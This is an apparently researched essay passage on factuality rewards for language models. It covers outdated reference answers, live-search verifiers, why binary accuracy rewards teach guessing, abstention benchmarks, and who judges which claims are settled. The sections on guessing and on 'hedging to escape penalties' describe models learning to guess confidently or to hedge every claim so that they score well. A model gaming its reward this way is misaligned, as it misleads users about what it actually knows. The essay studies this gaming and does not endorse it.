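The chatbots answered 79.3% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% in the other five services. They read Hindi well, but their searches tended to return English pages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. The BBC's figure may not be the correct one, so this is partly a conflict between sources. Either way, a verifier with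 the same search engine would probably have rewarded the English figure. Such errors are systematic, so, like errors from expired references, they wouldn't average out in training.

Legal restrictions also limit live search. Every question came from a BBC story, but three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, which tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages without permission.

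The pages that a search returns may be wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The chatbots frequently made mistakes, often because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. If a reward relies on a live source collection, it could therefore be based on another model's errors.

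### Finding the page and noticing the change

A model may also be given the right information and not recognize that it replaces something older. To separate the two failures, Gracia asked five models about 59 serious corrections, first having them answer from memory. In 57% of cases, they gave neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. A model admitted not knowing in only one of the 295 answers.

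Gracia then placed the original and corrected passages side by side, so the models didn't have to search for them. The models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but developers can often get this information, since the EU publishes its corrections and a public database lists retractions. An explicit end date had a similar effect in the earlier tests with replaced recommendations.

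Everyday chatbots also give outdated answers, even on subjects with official pages. When Which?, a British consumer organization, asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advisory service that no longer exists.

For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations, an error that a newer document wouldn't fix.

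In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims just before it published its fact checks, and again afterwards. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Every model that had mistaken a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window for a real one answered correctly once the fact check was online. When asked about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct themselves, but two other Gemini models repeated the error. Google replied that the trial had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. The two versions may well differ, but someone building a verifier would probably use a developer channel too.

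Voting rules are a hard case because they vary by state and change with each election. McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

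Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, put the project's total at 151,872 answers so far, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the web version, McQue reports. The 13.9% figure combines outdated answers with other errors, so it doesn't show how many came from searches that found nothing and how many from old pages the chatbot treated as current.

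Another study, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found that accuracy was improving. In autumn 2025, 7 to 8% of the answers it tested from ChatGPT and Google's AI contained an error. In early 2026, when it tested them again in three states, none did. The study differed from the NPR test in its questions, states, months and definition of a fault. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. In Arizona, where candidates were still entering the race, every such list in the written answers was incomplete. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a September study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated.

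Most factuality rewards would not penalize those candidate lists. Everyone named was running, so a verifier that split the reply into claims would find support for each one. The lists were out of date only because they left people out. To detect those omissions, a verifier needs a complete and current list, such as the state's filing records.

### When a search beats a stored answer

These error rates allow a rough comparison of the fixed and dated views. Suppose a share $s$ of stored answers has expired and the rest are correct. Their average $J$ is $1 - 2s$ in the worst case. If a live search instead gives the wrong verdict a share $e$ of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, its $J$ is $1 - 2e$. The search is the better verifier once $s$ is larger than $e$. Under the earlier formula for random changes, that happens after

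$$\Delta = -T \ln(1 - e)$$

If the search is wrong 10% of the time, which is about the error rate of the lookup and the better chatbots, stored answers that last six years on average become less accurate than the search after about eight months. Those that last 22 years on average remain more accurate for a little over two years. If the search is wrong 20% of the time, as it was for Hindi news, these times rise to 16 months and nearly five years.

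The comparison favors fixed references for much of what developers use them for. The chemical symbol for gold won't change, so a stored answer will always be more reliable than a search that is sometimes wrong. A large set of stored answers about facts that last only a few years would need checking at least yearly to be worth keeping. The classes in RecencyQA could help a developer separate these facts from lasting ones. A voter registration deadline doesn't need random rechecks or a new search for each reply, because the election office publishes the date on which it expires.

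## Do accuracy rewards teach false certainty?

Accuracy rewards can teach a model to guess even when the reference answer is correct and current. If "I don't know" earns nothing, the model scores better by guessing than by admitting that it lacks the answer, and users can't tell its guesses from its knowledge. This is more worrying for contested claims, where an honest reply may be neither yes nor no.

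### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, make the best-known version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They blame two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and some errors are unavoidable even if every training document is true. The proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them:

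$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the same model's error rate when sorting true statements from random false ones. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of plausible true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small at this stage. Birthdays are hard because each has 364 wrong answers and nothing else in the text helps a model work out the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them many times.

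Accuracy rewards therefore don't create the problem, but later training fails to remove it because binary grading, like the binary correctness reward, never makes abstaining the best response. Whatever the model believes, some answer always has a chance of scoring 1.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that all but one grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, rates chats on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors would probably get 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose between versions of a model, so a more cautious version tends to lose.

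That argument is about tests, and OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A binary correctness reward affects the model more directly because it applies the same grading during training.

How strongly an accuracy reward encourages guessing depends on the odds of guessing right. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, four that abstain and four that guess at random. If the question asks for somebody's birthday, only about one such group in 100 contains a right guess. In the other groups, every reply earns 0 and the model learns nothing. If the question is multiple choice with four options, about two thirds of the groups contain a right guess, and each of those groups teaches the model to abstain less. Training on multiple-choice questions should therefore teach guessing much faster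 than training on obscure dates.

The argument is better evidence that accuracy rewards teach guessing than that they teach false certainty. A binary reward ignores hedges, so it pushes a model to answer but not to sound sure. It also doesn't correct a model that already sounds too sure, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary training left stated confidence at 90 to 100% almost every time.

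### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty, which is linked to the confidence threshold in the same way as in RLEC. Test designers have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the rule and that the main tests should adopt it. A special test for hallucination has little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing. Without a stated threshold, no imperfect model can be best for both a crossword, where a wrong guess does little harm, and a drug dose, where it could be dangerous.

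Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They ran SimpleQA, without search, on four models that were leading in February 2026. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The shares of wrong and missing answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

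| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with the safeguard | Score when the prompt states a penalty of 1, without → with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty, the safeguard raised every score.

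Plain accuracy can also give a lower score to a model that could answer more questions correctly but often declines to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it usually declined to answer. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough, though. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by always answering "I don't know."

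### Can a model tell which answers to withhold?

One reply to the proposal is that test scores aren't the main incentive. Wei Xing, writing on the news site ScienceAlert, argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. On that view, companies would keep selling confident models even if every leaderboard changed. This is probably partly right, but Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't force every company to build models that always answer.

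A more technical reply is that models can't tell their errors from their knowledge well enough. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. It gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 71% of the time, close to the 69% that RLCR achieved. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With that 71% figure at 85%, about the top of the range they found in the literature, it would still lose about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at 95% or higher.

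If a model can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a penalty for errors punishes it for lacking that ability. It can avoid errors only by withholding a great deal of good information, which developers mostly won't accept. Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead, saying "I think" when they might well answer differently if asked again. This requires only that the wording match the consistency of the model's own answers, which is the aim of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors will remain.

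They explicitly set aside contested claims. Their standard works poorly for such claims because a model trained on one-sided answers can be consistent and still misstate the evidence.

There is also limited direct evidence on penalties in training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with the same rewards that RLEC ends up using. They trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested mainly at 65% and 85%. Across twelve runs, they found no consistent gain from their changes to the training.

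Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release worked better. On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence released 20.2% of answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector released 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining.

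Each of the twelve runs used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. He and colleagues did get a model to abstain more as the target rose, though its accuracy stayed well short of the target. The failure on NQ-Open is more worrying because the selector was trained on TriviaQA, which also consists of short factual questions. Those two sets are much more similar to each other than either is to a dispute about alcohol.

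### What reasoning training did to abstention

Most of these experiments use questions that have an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. They sort them into six overlapping kinds:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer. Whether moderate drinking protects the heart would arguably belong here.
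- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training, as with the most populous country for a model trained in 2022.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on a person's viewpoint, as with whether voter ID laws are fair.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary detail is missing. One question gives a dog's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, without the dog's weight.
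- **Underspecified intent:** it isn't clear what the user wants to know.

A caveat or a partial answer counts as abstaining in this test, so "China, though this may have changed" would pass. A model fails only by answering as if nothing were wrong, which makes the test a fairly good measure of false certainty. A small language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

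Models did well on some sets of questions with unknown answers but struggled with the other five kinds of question. Making a model larger barely helped. On stale questions, the more accurate models abstained less.

Kirichenko and colleagues' main finding is that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models often made up a missing number and solved the resulting problem. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but generally made its abstention worse.

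These two models learned mainly by imitating reasoning that another model had written, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of accuracy rewards. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the stages based on example answers and human preferences, then got worse in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards for mathematics and instruction-following.

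In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions different models left unanswered. The totals can be compared only between models from the same family.

| Family | Ordinary model | Trained to imitate reasoning | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
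| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

For the two Qwen models, imitation accounts for nearly the whole drop. But the reasoning they imitated came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so they could have copied a habit that DeepSeek-R1 learned from its reward. The comparison can't show whether they did.

The DeepSeek row also complicates the simple story, because it shows that a model can answer more often and be less overconfident. R1 attempted far more questions than its predecessor, but on the questions both models attempted, its calibration error was lower (0.32, down from 0.50) and its accuracy was higher (34.6%, up from 27.5%). Reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention, either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o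 mini did. Its later o4-mini declined almost none.

Encouragingly, models often show signs of doubt even when their final answers don't. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning of models that then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it isn't.

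This is compatible with the claim that models can't recognize their own errors, because the tasks differ. A model can notice that a problem lacks a number just by reading it carefully, but judging whether a half-remembered date is right requires knowledge it lacks. A contested claim is probably closer to the first case. Scientists' disagreement about alcohol, for example, is widely reported, so a model can learn about it like any other fact. For such questions, the model may already have learned about the disagreement, and the reward only has to stop discouraging it from saying so. A prompt that described when to abstain did make both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often.

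### Four answers to a disputed claim

The rewards in earlier sections treat a disputed claim very differently. Take the question of whether moderate drinking protects the heart, with "no" as the stored answer, and suppose the search returns three older studies that found a benefit and two newer ones that didn't. Consider four replies:

- **Flat:** "Moderate drinking doesn't protect the heart."
- **Hedged:** "Moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart."
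- **Report:** "Older observational studies found a benefit, newer genetic studies did not, and no large trial has settled it."
- **Abstention:** "I don't know."

The figures below follow from the definitions of the rewards, and nobody has measured them. The contradiction check comes from Binary RAR and gives 1 unless some document contradicts the reply. The precision score is the first term of Meta's reward, $F/(T+1)$, with a verifier that accepts a claim if any document supports it. The confidence score is RLCR's, $c-(q-c)^2$, with "probably" treated as 80% confidence.

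| Reply | Binary match | Contradiction check | Precision | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hedged | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 or 0 | 0.96 |
| Report | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 at most |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 at most |

A binary match rewards any reply that contains "no". If six of eight replies contain it and the other two are a report and an abstention, the report gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as "Sydney" in the Canberra example. The confidence score is also higher for the flat reply, but only by 0.04. When four replies are flat and four are hedged, though, the usual training formula turns this difference into advantages of +1 for the flat replies and −1 for the hedged ones. So a reward meant to teach honest confidence can push a model quite hard towards false certainty when the stored answers are one-sided.

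The contradiction check errs in the other direction. Any flat answer to a disputed question contradicts some source, so it earns 0, and the careful report earns no more than "I don't know". Binary RAR greatly reduced wrong answers on settled questions, where abstaining is often sensible. On disputed questions, the same reward could teach a well-informed model to say "I don't know". If the search returned only the newer studies, the flat answer would earn 1 too.

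The report gets the highest precision score, but only because it contains three claims instead of one. A flat "yes" and a flat "no" would both earn 0.50, since some document supports each.

The two uncertain cells in the hedged row depend on how the software handles a hedge. A claim extractor, the program that splits a reply into checkable statements, can delete "probably" from "probably doesn't protect", so that only the bare claim is checked and hedging changes nothing. It can also keep the word, and the verifier then has to determine what evidence would support a "probably". Or it can discard the sentence as too vague to check, and a reply with no claims scores 0.

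Reports of a dispute have a similar problem. If the extractor drops the attribution, "older studies found a benefit" becomes "moderate drinking protects the heart", and the next clause becomes the opposite claim. A lenient verifier would then accept both claims, although they can't both be true. A strict verifier would reject both and accept only the claim about large trials, reducing the report's score from 0.75 to 0.25.

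The report scores badly in two columns because it never reaches a conclusion. If it opened with "probably not", it would score 1 for the binary match, 0.96 for confidence and 0.80 for precision. Its score on the contradiction check would still depend on the hedge. A developer could remove much of the conflict between these rewards by asking for a qualified conclusion followed by the evidence, but nothing in these rewards would train the model to make its hedges match its actual uncertainty.

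### Hedging to escape penalties

When hedged errors are penalized less than flat ones, a model can avoid penalties by hedging everything. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, six supported and four not, for a precision score of $6/11$, or 0.55. If the extractor discards hedged statements, adding "possibly" to the four unsupported claims raises the score to $6/7$, or 0.86. That would be fine if readers could use the hedges to identify the shaky claims. But under a contradiction check that excuses hedged claims, the safest policy is to write "possibly" before all ten, so the hedges give readers no information about any of them.

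*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this in a different task, describing images. A judge model compares the trained model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and counts the errors. Its instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. If a photo plainly shows a red awning, "a red or orange awning" is a mistake. A second rule limits hedging overall:

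$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of vague phrases in the caption, such as "might be" or "A or B", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length. The constant $c$ sets how much each extra vague phrase reduces the reward. If $c$ is 0.2 and three vague phrases are allowed, a caption with eight keeps only 37% of its reward.

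The method also keeps the model from earning a perfect reward by saying very little. If the judge finds no differences to check, the caption gets a neutral reward. When the researchers instead used a single overall score as the reward, the model made fewer false claims but wrote shorter captions and left out more of what was in the picture.

The two rules would have very different results on disputed facts. Counting vague phrases would penalize the wording that a careful answer about alcohol needs, but would not penalize an unqualified answer. An allowance based on length doesn't help, since a short answer to a disputed question may need more hedges than a long answer about Canberra. A developer would have to base the allowance on how unsettled the question is.

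The better rule is to penalize a hedge only when the evidence supports a definite claim. It would penalize "vaccines probably don't cause autism" but not "moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart." The captioning judge can check a hedge against the photo. For a scientific dispute, the nearest equivalent to the photo is a graded review of the evidence, like the GRADE ratings that tie "probably" to moderate certainty, and somebody has to write that review before a judge can use it.

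### Chatbots that stopped declining

Two studies of chatbots in public use seem to show the predicted harm. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tests ten leading chatbots every month on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero.

The share of chatbot replies that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%, so users were more likely to get the truth. But among replies that weren't refusals, the false share also rose, from about 26% to 35%, so users had more reason to distrust any answer they got.

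A reward for guessing would produce this pattern, but so would several other changes. A company can eliminate non-answers by connecting a chatbot to live search, which may then find the false claim on an unreliable website. It can also relax a rule against discussing the news, in which case the earlier refusals came from that rule and had little to do with uncertainty. The news also changed between the two audits. NewsGuard has a commercial interest, since it supplies AI developers with data for training and safeguards. Its test uses provably false claims, so it can't show how the chatbots handle claims still in dispute.

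The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services and compared the replies with the government's website. The models were generally accurate, but some answers were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B answered a question that was underspecified, in AbstentionBench's terms, when it gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

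The institute concludes that chatbots don't reliably admit when they don't know an answer. It also found that forcing models to be brief made them less accurate, so some of the errors may come from instructions about length rather than from training.

Neither study can separate the effect of the reward from other differences between the products. The Open Data Institute compared models from different companies, which differ in size, data and training. NewsGuard compared the same brands a year apart, with different models behind them. To isolate the reward, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions, reward only one for abstaining or for honest confidence, and audit both the same way. Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison with small models, and the reward did make the difference. Only the companies that train the large chatbots could repeat it at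 full scale.

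## Who decides what counts as settled?

To penalize a hedge about vaccines but allow one about alcohol, a developer must first decide which question is still open. Developers make the same decision when they leave disputed questions out of training, pick a reference answer for scoring confidence, or separate the factual part of a political question from the rest. Judging how soon an answer will change is easier because later events show whether the judgment was right, while often no event shows whether a dispute was genuine.

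Whoever or whatever sorts claims into settled and open can make two kinds of mistake. If a settled claim is treated as open, the reward teaches false balance, and the model may write that experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism. The opposite mistake teaches false certainty, such as answering a flat "no" when asked whether alcohol benefits the heart. The options for sorting claims are a language model, expert bodies, a chosen set of sources such as Wikipedia, a government, and agreement among people who usually disagree.

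### A truthfulness standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argued that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard depends on whether a statement is true, whatever the system believes, because a rule that required only sincerity would favor systems that had come to believe convenient falsehoods.

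Evaluators would first estimate how likely a statement is to be false, using everything known, including evidence that appeared later. They would then ask whether an AI system could have known better at the time. To find out, they could have a group of benchmark AI systems also score the statement's accuracy, and call the statement negligent only if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score it below a threshold. Because the comparison is with other systems, a company can't excuse a falsehood by releasing a weak model. The standard also rises as the benchmark systems improve.

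Adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would test whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Industry could set up these bodies, or the law could require them.

Evaluators would be unable to answer some questions, such as how minimum wage laws affect employment. For these, Evans and colleagues suggest penalizing overconfident answers and allowing any answer that is tentative enough. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The evaluators would only have to recognize that a question is open, not answer it. The main test for a settled question is whether its answer is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly.

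This suits the alcohol question, where a flat "yes" or "no" would probably fail and a careful report of the evidence would pass. As a training reward, it leaves room for needless hedging, because a less confident statement is always safer. Evans and colleagues expect irritated users to keep developers from adding caveats everywhere, but users don't take part when a verifier computes a reward, so the developer would have to penalize needless hedging separately. People could also argue about whose investigations count as thorough.

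### How evaluators get captured

The greatest danger in the proposal is that political interests take control of the evaluators. In a politicized field, somebody might appoint sympathetic judges, who then make slanted rulings. Later rulings build on earlier ones, because evaluators follow precedent or use AI systems they previously approved, so the slant can outlast the people who introduced it. Honest mistakes can persist in the same way. Reinforcement learning could shorten the cycle, since a developer may train a model on one verifier's judgments and then use that model as the next verifier.

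Many powerful people would have a motive to take over the evaluators. A governing party may want to keep a scandal quiet, and a company may want to hide its environmental record. Opponents who can't take over the evaluators can still try to discredit them.

Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats, and they see it as a warning sign if a view is banned no matter how carefully a system words it. They want rulings to rest on evidence instead of precedent, and they want many rulings to stay provisional. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but easier to capture at least one. A decentralized body modeled on Wikipedia or a prediction market might be harder to capture, because its contributors are scattered and hard to identify. These suggestions are untested, and Evans and colleagues call for experiments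 in narrow areas first.

### A language model as the judge

Many verifiers are already language models, so the easiest option is to ask one whether a claim is contested. The risk is too many false alarms. Gemini's rate was 16% on ConflictBench's contentious questions. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims in a training set are contested and the model flags all 10. At a 16% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 14 of the 90 settled claims, so most of its flags would be wrong. At half that rate, over 40% would still be wrong.

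A model's political lean could affect which claims it treats as settled. The Washington Post found a left lean in chatbots, which is a reason for concern. But its analysis covered answers to users, and a model that leans left in conversation may still grade evidence fairly when given the studies.

There is stronger evidence that the verdict depends on what a search returns. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favor China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the different sources and systems behind each language. A developer who used such a tool as a verifier could therefore reward a claim in one language and penalize the same claim in another.

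Evans and colleagues add that evaluators should understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge. Human experts could meet that condition on almost every question in 2021, but it is getting harder to meet as models improve. A developer may need to use another model as the judge, which people will find difficult to check.

### Experts, trusted sources and governments

Expert bodies can weigh evidence in ways that a system that only counts documents can't, but they are slow. Systematic reviews take 67 weeks on average, so a claim can be well established for a year before a review confirms it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that wanted an AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. A strict standard might have blocked that true and useful statement because it was hard to verify at the time.

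A fixed list of trusted sources is faster and covers more questions. Wikipedia is the obvious choice, and Evans and colleagues admire how quickly it takes in new information. But its citations of retracted papers remain for years, and a reward based on it would also rely on those papers. Whoever compiles the list also partly decides the answers, just as whoever weights the alcohol studies partly decides the result.

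A government can enforce its decisions, as the United States has begun to do through the purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, but it often has a stake in the answer. Lin and Blachez (2026) report an extreme case in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. A government can get much the same benefit from putting a settled question off limits as from making a model repeat a falsehood.

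### Agreement among people who usually disagree

The last candidate has no appointed judge. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers attach short notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large group with the same politics could get one approved.

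Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced the vote. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's leniency. The product $f_u f_n$ represents viewpoint, and is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, measures approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

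Nobody enters the users' politics. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and in practice $f_u$ closely follows the left-right divide. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each number:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\text{squares of } \mu, i_u, i_n) + 0.03\,(\text{squares of } f_u, f_n)$$

Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the software attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. X displays a note if its helpfulness score, $i_n$, is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if $i_n$ is −0.08 or lower. It labels notes in between "needs more ratings".

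Suppose raters call half of all notes helpful on average, and $f_u$ is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. With those numbers fixed, a note with eight ratings would score as follows.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Helpfulness score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight left-leaning raters, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.08 | Needs more ratings |
| Four from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.49 | Displayed |
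| Four from each side, three of each "helpful" | 75% | 0.25 | Needs more ratings |
| Four left "helpful", four right "not helpful" | 50% | 0 | Needs more ratings |

The top two notes have the same share of votes, but one has support from only the left. The software attributes five sixths of that note's extra approval to viewpoint and one sixth to helpfulness.

After a provisional round, the software drops raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with authors of poor notes, and runs the calculation again. In the early data, these filters removed about half of all raters.

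The method did better than the vote in a survey experiment. Twitter users who saw notes selected by the method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. For notes selected by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey, the reduction for the method's notes was 26%. Republicans in particular found the notes it selected more helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that contributors and their notes became less polarized after the change, although the study measured polarization with the algorithm's own estimates.

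### Using the ratings as a reward

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models on these ratings, using a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and use it as the reward. People would still rate every note before X displayed it.

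The paper is a proposal and reports no training results. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write persuasive but false notes, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. If a post claims that vaccines cause autism, for example, a plain correction that one political camp accepts and the other rejects would score 0 under the scoring above, while a bland note advising parents to ask their doctor might please three quarters of each camp and score 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or angles, but that wouldn't necessarily help the plain correction.

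The Community Notes team has since trained a version of Grok on notes that people had found helpful, as described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A second model predicts how raters will judge each draft and filters out weak ones. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since X admitted AI writers in September 2025.

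These results show that models can write notes the raters approve of. They don't show how much the training contributed, since the system also chooses its posts carefully and deletes notes that are doing badly. The model was also trained to win approval, so a high approval rate can't show whether it has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

An AI writer without this special training did well too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, submitted 1,614 AI-written notes to X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, left-leaning raters scored them higher by nearly the same margin, and right-leaning raters by only about one point. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI notes tended to arrive later and collected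 fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

### What the crowd leaves undecided

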